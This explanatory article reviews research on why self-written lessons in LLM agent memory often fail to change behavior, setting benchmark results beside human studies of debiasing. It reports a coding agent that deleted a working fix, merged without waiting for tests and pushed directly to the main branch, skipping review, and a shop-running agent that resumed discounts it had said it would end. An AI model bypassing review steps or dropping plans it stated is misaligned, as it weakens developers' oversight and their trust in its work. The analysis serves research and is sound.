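# Why self-written lessons in agent memory may fail to change later behavior

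## How does an agent write lessons for itself, and what must happen for one to work?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. When an attempt goes wrong, many agents review the record and write themselves a lesson, which is a short text on what to do differently. This step is called reflection. The software around the model saves the lesson and adds it to the model's input before later tasks. Writing a lesson leaves the model itself unchanged, so the method is much cheaper than retraining and works even with models whose internals are private. However, the agent may not behave differently after receiving the lesson.

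Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes building a phone and web app with Anthropic's model Claude as the coding agent. One background process had to check every minute whether a concert had started. It never worked, because the code was written for one date format and the database driver returned another. Meiklejohn released an emergency fix on the night of a show. The next day Claude wrote a companion process with the same fault and, in the same change, removed the fix from the original. A further repair reached only one of the two processes, and the other failed silently until someone noticed that no shows had gone live for two days. Meiklejohn counts five occurrences of the bug. Along the way, Meiklejohn added a rule to the instruction file that Claude reads at the start of each session, telling it to verify how the program runs and not just whether the code looks correct.

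Claude's own notes were about a different habit. Days later, while fixing another bug, it merged a change without waiting for the automated tests and then pushed a second change straight to the main branch, which skips review. It apologized and saved a note against pushing to main. By Meiklejohn's count, Claude's memory prevented no mistakes.

Some details complicate the story's moral. Claude saved no note after the first round of careless pushes, so it had none of its own to ignore the second time, although the essay elsewhere mentions a note saved and broken within one session. The half-finished repair also seems to predate the developer's rule about verifying. And a mistake that a note did prevent would leave no record to count.

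A second case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees kept talking the agent into discount codes. One of them questioned the point of a 25% employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. The agent agreed and said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had tools for keeping notes, but Anthropic does not report that it saved this plan, so the lapse may not have involved a written lesson at all. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. In a later phase, the company put a second agent in charge of the first. The Decoder reported that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but that the overall results were mixed.

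### Weights, context and the loop of actions

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model that are learned during training and stay fixed while people use it. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including the instructions, the task, the conversation so far and any lessons the software has inserted.

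An agent is this same model run in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search or a command. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing the next action. The full record of actions and results is called a trajectory. When the session ends, the context is lost. The next session uses the same weights and starts with an empty context unless the software carries something over.

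Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, writes one step of the loop as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x_t$ is the latest input, $g_t$ is the goal, and $\mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t)$ is what the software retrieves from the memory $M_t$ for this input. Saving a lesson changes $M_t$ but not $\theta$. So a lesson can affect an action only through $\mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t)$, and it competes with everything else in the context and with the habits that training has put into $\theta$.

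According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, instruction files and the notes Claude writes for itself load at the start of every session as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a developer needs a hook, which is code that runs before the agent uses a tool.

### Reflexion

Much of the later work on self-written lessons builds on a design by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It runs as follows.

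1. An actor, which is the language model with its tools, attempts the task and leaves a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a comparison with the correct answer, a set of software tests, a simple rule (such as "the agent has repeated one action more than three times with the same response") or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try instead.
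4. The software adds the reflection to a memory that holds only a few notes, usually between one and three. Older ones drop out.
5. The actor tries the same task again with those notes in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the tries run out.

In one published example, an agent in a simulated room had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, next to a lamp, and picked it up. Then it walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search, writing that it should have looked for the lamp first. It also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went directly to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. It needed the lamp's location, which was useful only because the agent was retrying the same room. The diagnosis about search order is doubtful,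 since the agent had already seen the lamp and then lost track of where it was. Reflexion's logs contain other diagnoses that are plainly false.

Reflexion's best-known result is on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Using GPT-4, the agent solved 91.0% of them, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 in a single try. The 91.0% score was a record in 2023 but has since been beaten. Reflexion's lesser-known results are more useful for understanding when a reflection helps.

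In the household simulation, the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, but the evaluator checked each attempt against the correct answer, which an agent at work seldom has. Shinn and colleagues also compared reflection with pasting the previous trajectory into the context. Reflection scored 8 percentage points higher, which is decent evidence that a written note provides a benefit that a bare record does not.

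On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, 77.1% against 80.1%. The agent wrote its own tests, and 16.3% of the solutions that passed them on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong solution passes, the loop ends and the agent never reflects on it. An experiment on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, in the programming language Rust, measured the effects of tests and written reflection separately. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. With reflection but no tests it solved only 52%, because the agent could not tell which programs were already correct and damaged some of them. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible.

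Two further tests produced no gain. On a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because neither the scores nor the reflections were improving. A small open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

### From retries to new tasks

In Reflexion, an agent uses its notes when it retries the same task. Later designs apply lessons to tasks the agent has not seen, which requires choosing what to generalize and which notes to retrieve. They mostly store rules, summaries or lessons distilled from trajectories.

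*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent practise on training tasks with Reflexion-style retries and keeps every trajectory. A model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, or looks for patterns across successes at different tasks, and edits a shared list of general rules. It can add a rule, rewrite one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two, and the software deletes it if the count reaches zero, which helps guard against bad advice drawn from a lucky success. The agent gets one try at a new task, for which it reads the whole list of rules and the full records of a few similar past successes.

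*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes lessons as it works through a series of tasks, with no separate practice stage. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, without a correct answer to check against. It then extracts at most three items, which are strategies if it judged the attempt a success and warnings if it judged it a failure. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Retrieval, the choice of which stored items to place in the context, compares task descriptions and by default fetches only the items from the most similar past task. The prompt includes an instruction to discuss at every step whether to use each item. New items go into the store without pruning.

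Other designs keep one growing document. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question with the current document in its context. The same model, prompted to act as a curator, then rewrites the document. It adds what seems reusable, such as working code, and corrects or removes what seems wrong. It makes these judgments without an answer key. Smaller models gained little because they produced few correct solutions worth saving and filled the document with flawed ones.

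Repeatedly rewriting a document of lessons can also erase most of it. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that one such document shrank in a single step from 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no document. Their design avoids wholesale rewriting by keeping a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and a running count of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. A generator does the tasks, a reflector draws lessons from the trajectories, and a curator turns those lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code merges the new entries into the list, and a cleaning step removes near-duplicates.

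Skill files are a more recent format. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes them as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can load. Under the Agent Skills standard, the agent sees only each skill's name and description at start-up and opens the rest when a task calls for it. The format suits guidance from people, but an agent that can save files can also write its own skills. Whoever writes the skill, the agent is unlikely to open it if the description is vague, even if the lesson inside is good.

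### The stages a lesson must pass

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval, while Du divides it into writing, managing and reading. Both schemes are sensible for describing memory systems, but they stop when the text reaches the model, and they treat writing a lesson as one step even though it can go wrong in several ways. To see whether a lesson changes behavior, it helps to follow it from the failure that prompted it to the next situation where it applies.

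The agent, or someone watching it, has to notice the failure. Meiklejohn's broken process wrote an error to its log every minute for a day, and nobody looked. Detection need not be perfect, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model's judgments were correct 72.7% of the time on tasks from a shopping site, and when they simulated judges with 70% to 90% accuracy, the agent's success rate barely changed.

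The agent then has to find the cause through reflection. Du warns that an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always fails with a certain setting will avoid that setting from then on, and so never see evidence that its note is wrong.

An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still write a lesson that is too narrow or too broad. "The lamp is on desk 1" is true in one room but misleads the agent in a room where the lamp is somewhere else. "Verify how the program runs" is good advice everywhere, but it is so general that the agent must recognize in the middle of a job when to apply it. Anthropic recommends instructions concrete enough to check, such as naming the test command to run before saving a change to the code.

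The lesson has to stay in memory, and in Reflexion the next three notes can push it out. Du warns that when an agent summarizes its history repeatedly, a rare but important instruction from the first day, such as "never call the production database directly," can be lost by the third round of compression.

The software must then retrieve the lesson for the right task. Loading every note for every task avoids having to choose, but it can make the instruction file too long. Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines because agents follow longer ones less consistently, and Meiklejohn's had passed 500.

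Finally, the agent must act on what it reads. Du notes that agents sometimes ignore retrieved records or use them inconsistently. Similarly, people who have been warned about a bias (a systematic tendency to err in one direction) still tend to show it.

These stages multiply. Take some invented numbers, chosen only to show the arithmetic. An agent makes a certain mistake in 40% of runs. It notices the failure with probability 0.9 and, having noticed, finds the true cause with probability 0.5. Assume that scope and storage never go wrong. The software retrieves the lesson on the right occasion with probability 0.8, and the agent acts on a retrieved lesson with probability 0.7. Then

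$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.25$$

and the mistake rate falls by a quarter, from 40% to about 30%. No stage in this example is worse than a coin toss and most are good, yet a developer who watches ten runs before and ten runs after should expect to see the mistake four times and then three. That would look very much like a note that does nothing.

Improving the weakest stage reduces mistakes the most. If the agent always followed the lessons it retrieved, raising that rate from 0.7 to 1.0, its mistake rate would fall to about 26%. Raising the rate of correct diagnosis from 0.5 to 0.9 would instead lower it to about 22%.

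The average also combines two different outcomes. The agent notices and diagnoses a mistake once, when it writes the lesson, but has to retrieve the lesson and act on it in every run. In 45% of cases the agent writes a sound lesson, and its mistake rate drops to about 18%. In the other 55%, the rate stays at 40% however often the agent reads its notes.

Even that assumes a wrong lesson is harmless, and Reflexion's 52% result without tests gives some reason to doubt it. If a misdiagnosed lesson raised the mistake rate from 40% to 50%, the overall average would be about 34%, which would erase nearly half of the gain.

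## Do agents that write their own guidance perform better?

Agents that write their own guidance sometimes perform better. In published tests, agents that wrote lessons after attempting tasks mostly gained 3 to 17 percentage points on similar tasks. Agents that wrote themselves advice before attempting any tasks gained almost nothing in one large study and lost about ten points in another.

### Studies that found gains

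In ReasoningBank, an agent grades its own attempts and saves lessons from them. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Compared with the same agent without memory, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent also needed fewer steps. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in real software projects, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points.

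The largest gains come from Agentic Context Engineering, the design that keeps lessons as a list of separate entries. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the plain agent averaged 42.4% across the benchmark's success measures, while an agent with a list built from training tasks averaged 59.4%. The average was still 57.2% when the agent had no correct answers during training and could learn only from the results of running its code. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 85.5% on Formula, a set of calculations from company filings, and from 75.2% to 90.2% on a medical diagnosis test.

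*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) separated the practice tasks from the test more strictly. Its benchmark, Gaia2, simulates a phone with 12 apps. The agent, running on GPT-5-mini, tried each of 244 practice tasks once, learned whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson from each attempt. Each lesson has a trigger and an action. For example, when the agent has to message people known only by name, it should first look up their email addresses. The test used the same apps with different contacts, files and appointments. For each test task, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, picked the 20 most relevant lessons.

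The success rate, averaged across two task types, rose from 48.3% to 56.1%. In raw counts, the agent succeeded in 125 of 228 attempts, up from 107. The 18 extra successes are encouraging, but runs of the same agent vary, and the test contained only 76 distinct tasks. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, the success rate rose only slightly, from 36.7% to 38.0%.

Beating an agent without memory is also a fairly weak test. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) compares several ways of using a failure on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. It reports that an agent solved 92 of 165 tasks when it trained a small set of additional weights after a mistake and then retried. The agent solved fewer when it simply retried, kept reflections in its context or collected them in a skills file.

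### Studies that found no gain, or a loss

The most discouraging result comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for skill files. Its current version has 87 professional tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river data, and an automatic test decides whether each attempt passes. Three agents did the tasks with no skills, with skills people had written, and with skills the agents had written themselves.

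To produce the self-written skills, an agent read the task's instructions and inspected its files. It was told to write guidance for this type of task without solving the task itself. A fresh agent then attempted the task with that guidance available.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
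| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In the current version of SkillsBench, self-written skills lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In the first version, self-written skills lowered pass rates by only 1.3 points on average. Li and colleagues built a new task format for the current version so that writing and solving run as two separate sessions, which may explain some of the difference.

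In both versions, the agent wrote the guidance before attempting the task, so it had no mistakes to learn from and no feedback on whether its ideas worked. SkillsBench therefore tests whether a model can write useful advice from what it already knows. Learning from a failure is a different ability, so these results are not evidence that reflecting on mistakes does harm.

Li and colleagues looked for causes by reading a small number of attempts, chosen because the differences between conditions were extreme. In one task, the agent had to compute the mass of a scanned object. In its self-written skill, the agent asserted that the scan was in millimetres and converted the units, so when it ran the supplied script, it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens this example. In another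 task, Claude Code spent the whole trial writing the skill and never reached the solution, although it had already produced a correct file while exploring.

Most often, the agent never opened the guidance. In the Codex and Gemini runs, ten of twelve attempts contained no mention of the generated skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but it's harder to see how an unread file could lower the score by 11 points. Missing data explains only a little of the loss. Li and colleagues divided by all 261 planned attempts per agent, including the three to eight that were missing. Even if every missing attempt had passed, Gemini's loss would still be about 8 points. The evidence that this kind of self-written guidance fails to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that its content does harm.

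The benchmark's selection process also inflates the measured benefit of human-written skills. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could do without guidance and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the designers picked skills of above-average quality. The gain of 18 to 25 points therefore applies to good guidance on tasks selected for needing it.

In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) ran a similar comparison on investment tasks, such as building a portfolio or checking it against a client's rules. In the self-written condition, the agent wrote one to three skill documents at the start of a task, reloaded them and then answered. Across eight working models, the average score was 0.366 with no skills and 0.371 with self-written ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to +0.011, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit. Human-written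 skills raised the score to 0.528, but they came with tested scripts and finance tools that the agents otherwise lacked, so much of that gain may come from the software.

In FinSkillBench, agents that wrote their own guidance did about as well as before, but used twice as many tokens in the median episode. They loaded the guidance in 97.7% of episodes, so a failure to open it doesn't explain the result. The agents may have written down procedures they already knew, in which case reading them back taught them nothing new about the task.

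### What separates the good results from the bad

The clearest difference between agents that benefit from their own guidance and agents that don't is the feedback they get. Zhang and colleagues varied the feedback while keeping the model and method the same. In the FiNER test, a model labels figures in financial documents with one of 139 tags. Lessons written with access to the correct tags raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%. Without the correct tags, accuracy was 71.1% when the agent learned before the test and 67.3% when it learned as it went through the test questions. A wrong tag produces no error message, so the agent could only guess which of its answers were wrong. On AppWorld, the agent did nearly as well without the answers as with them, probably because faulty code often fails visibly.

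Dynamic Cheatsheet, the design that rewrites a single document, showed the same pattern in these experiments. It improved accuracy on both FiNER and Formula when it had access to the correct answers and reduced it when it didn't.

Self-written lessons can help even when the feedback is imperfect. When Allard and colleagues hid the outcomes of the practice tasks, the agent judged its own success correctly only 70% of the time, which is about as accurate as ReasoningBank's judge. It scored 51.2% on the test, about 5 points lower than with true outcomes but still above the 48.3% baseline. Zhang and colleagues deliberately inserted harmful lessons. One harmful round in every five reduced FiNER accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%. When every round was harmful, accuracy fell to 66.7%, lower than with no lessons.

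Lessons also seem to work better when later tasks resemble the earlier ones. All the large gains came from agents that stayed with the same apps, websites or type of question. In the customer service benchmark, Allard and colleagues' agent improved slightly on airline and retail tasks but got worse on telecom tasks, from 30.0% to 28.3%. Each telecom task combines smaller problems in a new way, and the agent has to guide a simulated customer who also takes actions, so an old lesson is less likely to fit.

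*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests that include ReasoningBank. Ouyang and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer and point to WebArena tasks that span several websites. However, each model solved only one or two more of those 29 tasks. Similarity between tasks is also not enough without feedback, since the agents in SkillsBench wrote guidance for the exact task they attempted next and still did worse.

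A model's strength has a less predictable effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model on FiNER, gained only 2.4 points there, while three stronger models gained between 7 and 8, which fits the idea that weak models write poor lessons. But on AppWorld's standard tasks, GPT-5.1 gained 6 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 17, although they started at almost the same level. In FinSkillBench, four models did better with their own guidance and four did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score without guidance and lost the most from writing its own. A strong model may have less to gain from advice at its own level, and the advice still takes up time and context.

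One might also expect it to help if the software tested each lesson and kept only those that raised the score. The evidence for this is mixed. GEPA, a method for improving prompts, does roughly that. It tries out rewritten instructions on a separate set of tasks and uses the scores to decide which versions to develop. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison it gained 4 points on AppWorld, against 17 for their own method, which has no such test. So agents can improve a lot without selecting lessons by results, at least when the feedback behind the lessons is good. (The comparison comes from the inventors of the winning method, and GEPA also wrote much shorter guidance.)

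Testing is more useful as protection against harm. A single scored attempt would probably have exposed the faulty unit conversion in SkillsBench. But a strict test can leave the agent with no lessons at all. In one experiment in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, SkillOpt, a method that accepts an edit to a skill only if it passes validation, accepted none of the proposed edits.

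### Why a better average does not show that a mistake stopped

An agent's success rate can rise because it avoids an old mistake, or because it has learned where things are on a website or which tool to call first. The agent might also stop making one mistake but start making another, leaving its success rate unchanged.

Some of the gains above clearly have little to do with mistakes. On WebArena's shopping site, the ReasoningBank agent solved 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons drawn only from its successes, and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added. Lessons from successes alone therefore produced about 70% of the improvement.

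Allard and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Lessons from failures alone gave 58.9%, compared with 49.9% for lessons from successes alone. This is the best evidence in these studies that recording failures is worthwhile, though the advantage came entirely from search tasks, and the test had only 28 of them. It is still unclear whether each lesson prevented the mistake it described. When Allard and colleagues gave the agent randomly chosen lessons instead of relevant ones, the best setting still reached 53.8%, most of the way from 48.3% to 56.1%. If lessons worked mainly by stopping specific mistakes, choosing them at random should have lowered the score more. A plausible alternative is that a few dozen lessons of any kind teach the agent how the apps behave.

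They also ran each task three times. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while the share it completed at least once rose much less. So the agent mostly became more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time. Lessons that prevented occasional slips would have this effect, but the results don't show which slips those might be.

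Reading individual attempts can mislead too. In one practice task, the agent rescheduled an appointment by creating a new one but forgot to delete the original. It then wrote itself a procedure for rescheduling safely. On a later task, it had to replace several wine tastings with new events, and it repeatedly cited the procedure as it deleted each original. The procedure may have prompted the deletions, but the user had explicitly asked for them, so the agent might well have made them anyway.

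Counting repeated failures shows more directly whether lessons change behavior. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on a system for Vietnamese education, includes a run of 500 Formula questions in which the agent received new lessons after failures. It failed 142 times. For 115 of those failures (81%), at least one later failure had a closely similar description and diagnosis, and for 73 of them there were five or more. Zhang and colleagues measured an 18-point gain on the same benchmark, so a large average gain and frequent repetition of similar errors can plausibly occur on the same kind of task.

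Software matched the failures behind the 81% figure by the similarity of their descriptions, but two errors can sound alike without having the same cause. There was also no count from a run without lessons for comparison, so the lessons may have prevented many other repetitions.

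## Does knowing about a bias stop people from showing it?

Knowing about a bias usually doesn't stop people from showing it. In the classic experiments, people who heard about a bias just before a task mostly showed it about as strongly as people who hadn't. An agent reading a lesson is in a similar position, because it also depends on advice to change a judgment. In a few studies, though, people did correct themselves, and those studies give some idea of what a bare warning lacks.

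Santos and Gendler (2014), in *Knowing is Half the Battle*, coined the term "G.I. Joe fallacy" for the belief that knowing about a problem goes a long way towards solving it. The name comes from a 1980s cartoon that ended each public service message with the slogan in the paper's title. They point out that a shopper knows $19.99 is practically $20, yet it still feels like a much better deal. They argue that habits, emotional control and the situations people choose to be in influence behavior far more than knowledge does. They add that knowing about the fallacy doesn't protect people from it either.

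The essay is short and contains no experiment. Several of its examples are about how things feel, and people don't have to act on those feelings. A shopper who feels the pull of $19.99 can still round the price up before deciding. Another relies on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, which has since done poorly in large replication attempts.

Kristal and Santos developed the idea in a 2021 working paper by distinguishing two kinds of bias. Knowing about the first kind doesn't reduce it at all, much as the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. People could use what they know to correct the second kind, but they usually fail to do so when they decide. A well-timed reminder might therefore help with the second kind, but the first requires a different procedure or different surroundings.

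### Warnings about hindsight and anchoring

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, studied a version of it with general knowledge questions. Volunteers saw each question with two possible answers and the correct one circled. They then estimated the probability they would have given an answer if they hadn't seen which one was correct. For example, when asked about Aladdin's nationality, people who didn't know the answer gave the correct one, Chinese, a probability of 13%, while people who had seen it thought they would have given it 32%.

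In the last of three experiments, Fischhoff tried to remove the bias. One group received only the basic instructions, and another was also asked to pay as much attention to the task as possible. A third group read a description of the bias, an explanation of why it happens and a worked example with numbers. Fischhoff also advised this group to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed to fit. He compared the groups with 68 people from an earlier experiment who had answered without seeing the correct answers.

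| What participants received | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.526 |
| Questions with answers | 0.622 |
| Questions with answers, and a request to work hard | 0.618 |
| Questions with answers, and an explanation of the bias | 0.631 |

The explanation had no visible benefit. The 109 people in the three groups with answers had chosen their sessions by date, so the experiment was not properly randomized. Fischhoff also told the third group not to overcorrect, which may have kept some of them from correcting enough. But later research is consistent with the result. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might help.

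*Hindsight bias*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, describes a legal version of the experiment. Participants judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Among those who didn't know whether a flood had happened, 76% thought the risk was too small to require precautions. Among those who knew it had, 57% found the city negligent. An explicit instruction to avoid hindsight bias lowered this only to 56%.

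Fischhoff's explanation is that people fit a new fact into what they already know as soon as they hear it, and can't easily take it out again. One consequence is that they find it harder to think of reasons for the wrong answer. The advice to consider the wrong answer dealt only with that consequence.

However, an explanation can sometimes undo a false impression. Fischhoff cites a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard in which people received made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Participants went on believing what the scores implied about their ability even after the experimenters revealed that the scores were made up. When the experimenters also discussed why such impressions persist and how to weaken them, the false beliefs largely disappeared. The result may differ from Fischhoff's because his participants had to set aside true information rather than discard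 false information.

Research on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a number the person has just considered, also shows that the effect of a warning depends on how the bias arises. Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned people that an irrelevant number could influence their estimates, but the number still influenced them. Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that a warning made people move further from a number they had come up with themselves, but not from one the experimenter had supplied. For example, when asked what year George Washington became president, many Americans come up with 1776, know that it is too early, and try later years until they reach a plausible one.

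Epley and Gilovich argue that when people start from a number of their own that they know is wrong, they adjust it deliberately, so they can choose to adjust more. A number from someone else mainly influences people by bringing to mind facts that fit it, which they may not notice. Repetition seems similarly hard to resist. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (2018), participants gave extra weight to arguments merely because they had seen them several times, in some cases even after being warned about this effect.

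### The bias blind spot

A warning can also fail because people assume it applies to someone else. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) introduced the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to see bias in other people's judgments more readily than in one's own. In one of their studies, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how this kind of bias could have affected their ratings. They still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

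The blind spot is common. When Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 600 Americans, over 85% said they were less biased than the average American, and only one said they were more biased. *Bias in bias recognition*, a set of studies from 2020, found the same gap between self and others regardless of age, gender, ethnicity and education.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. Experience isn't a reliable defense either. *Biased and Biasing* (2025), a paper on the justice system, cites research in which experts were as susceptible to bias as novices, and argues that experience can make bias worse by strengthening a person's expectations.

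*The Bias Within The Bias*, a Scientific American blog essay, claims that popular books on bias leave readers more confident in their own judgment. The claim is plausible, but the essay's main evidence is the writer's own experience.

### Remembering past delays

Most of the warnings in the studies above came from an experimenter, whereas an agent's lesson is supposed to come from its own mistakes. The closest human parallel is the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that a project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Studies listed in *Backward planning* found that people underestimate completion times for many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

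Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, first studied 37 students who were finishing an honors thesis. On average, the students expected to need another 34 days, but those who finished within the study period took 55. Only 30% finished by the date of their best estimate. The students also gave a date that assumed everything would go as badly as it could, and fewer than half met it.

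People believed these predictions. In a second study, students said they were 74% certain they would finish a piece of schoolwork by the time they predicted, but 37% did. They were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their accuracy.

Students also knew that they tended to be late. In a classroom survey, they reported finishing about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected. To see whether students used this knowledge, Buehler and colleagues asked another group to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, and nearly all of these were plans in which nothing went wrong. Only 7% were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well.

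When asked, most of the students could recall finishing a project late. They blamed causes that were more temporary and more specific to the project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. A student who blames a broken printer for one delay has little reason to expect another. The students may have picked unusual cases to describe, so this doesn't prove they were making excuses. But it suggests one way a person can remember a failure accurately and learn nothing from it. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015) gives further reasons why experience often fails to correct judgment: feedback arrives late or covers only some decisions, and the causes of success or failure are hard to identify.

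The fourth study tested whether remembering helps. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Before predicting their finishing time, students did one of three things, assigned at random:

- The control group simply made a prediction.
- The recall group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and read an instruction to keep this in mind.
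- The recall-and-connect group did the same, and then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern. They also wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that could happen.

| | Control | Recall | Recall and connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days to finish | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days to finish | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
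| Average error in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling past assignments did almost nothing by itself to reduce students' optimistic bias. Students in the recall group had just written that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they still predicted finishing the current assignment much earlier than usual. Only the students who connected their record to the current assignment lost the bias.

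The connecting exercise made the students' predictions less biased but no more accurate. The average prediction was correct because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early. Individual predictions were still wrong by about two days. The exercise had no effect on when students did the work. They finished by their predicted dates more often because those dates were later.

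The exercise may have worked without making students use their past experience. Only 12.5% of the recall-and-connect group mentioned past experience when they listed their thoughts, and their predictions didn't track their own usual finishing times. Perhaps imagining any slower course of events would have been enough. The study didn't test this, because no group wrote such a story without first recalling their past. The experiment does show that a correct memory, retrieved just before a decision with an instruction to use it, can leave the decision unchanged. An agent with a relevant lesson in its context is in much the same position.

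### What correcting a bias requires

According to Wilson and Brekke (1994), people can correct a bias only if they notice that something is distorting their judgment, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the distortion, and are able to adjust their response. Failing to meet any of these conditions can leave the bias in place or produce a new error.

These conditions help explain the experimental results. The bias blind spot prevents people from noticing their own bias. Fischhoff warned people about the direction of the bias and gave an example of its size, but they still couldn't judge the questions as if they had never seen the answers. When people come up with a starting number themselves, they can adjust away from it, and a warning gives them a reason to adjust further.

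The recall group in the planning study is harder to classify. Those students knew the direction of their usual error, and their own records gave them some idea of its size, but they apparently failed to see that the record applied to this assignment. So "noticing" has to include recognizing that the bias occurs in the case at hand, not just knowing that one has it in general.

The size of the correction matters because people can overshoot. Suppose a prediction is too early by $b$ days on average, and someone moves it later by $c$ days. The average error that remains is $b - c$, which is smaller than the original error only if

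$$0 < c < 2b$$

A correction more than twice as large as the bias therefore makes the average prediction worse than no correction at all.

This happened in Buehler and colleagues' fifth study. Observers saw the control group's predictions from the tutorial experiment, along with those students' plans, their past finishing times or both. They then predicted when each student would finish. On average, the students' predictions were 1.3 days too early. The observers' predictions were 3.0 days later than the students', which made them 1.7 days too late.

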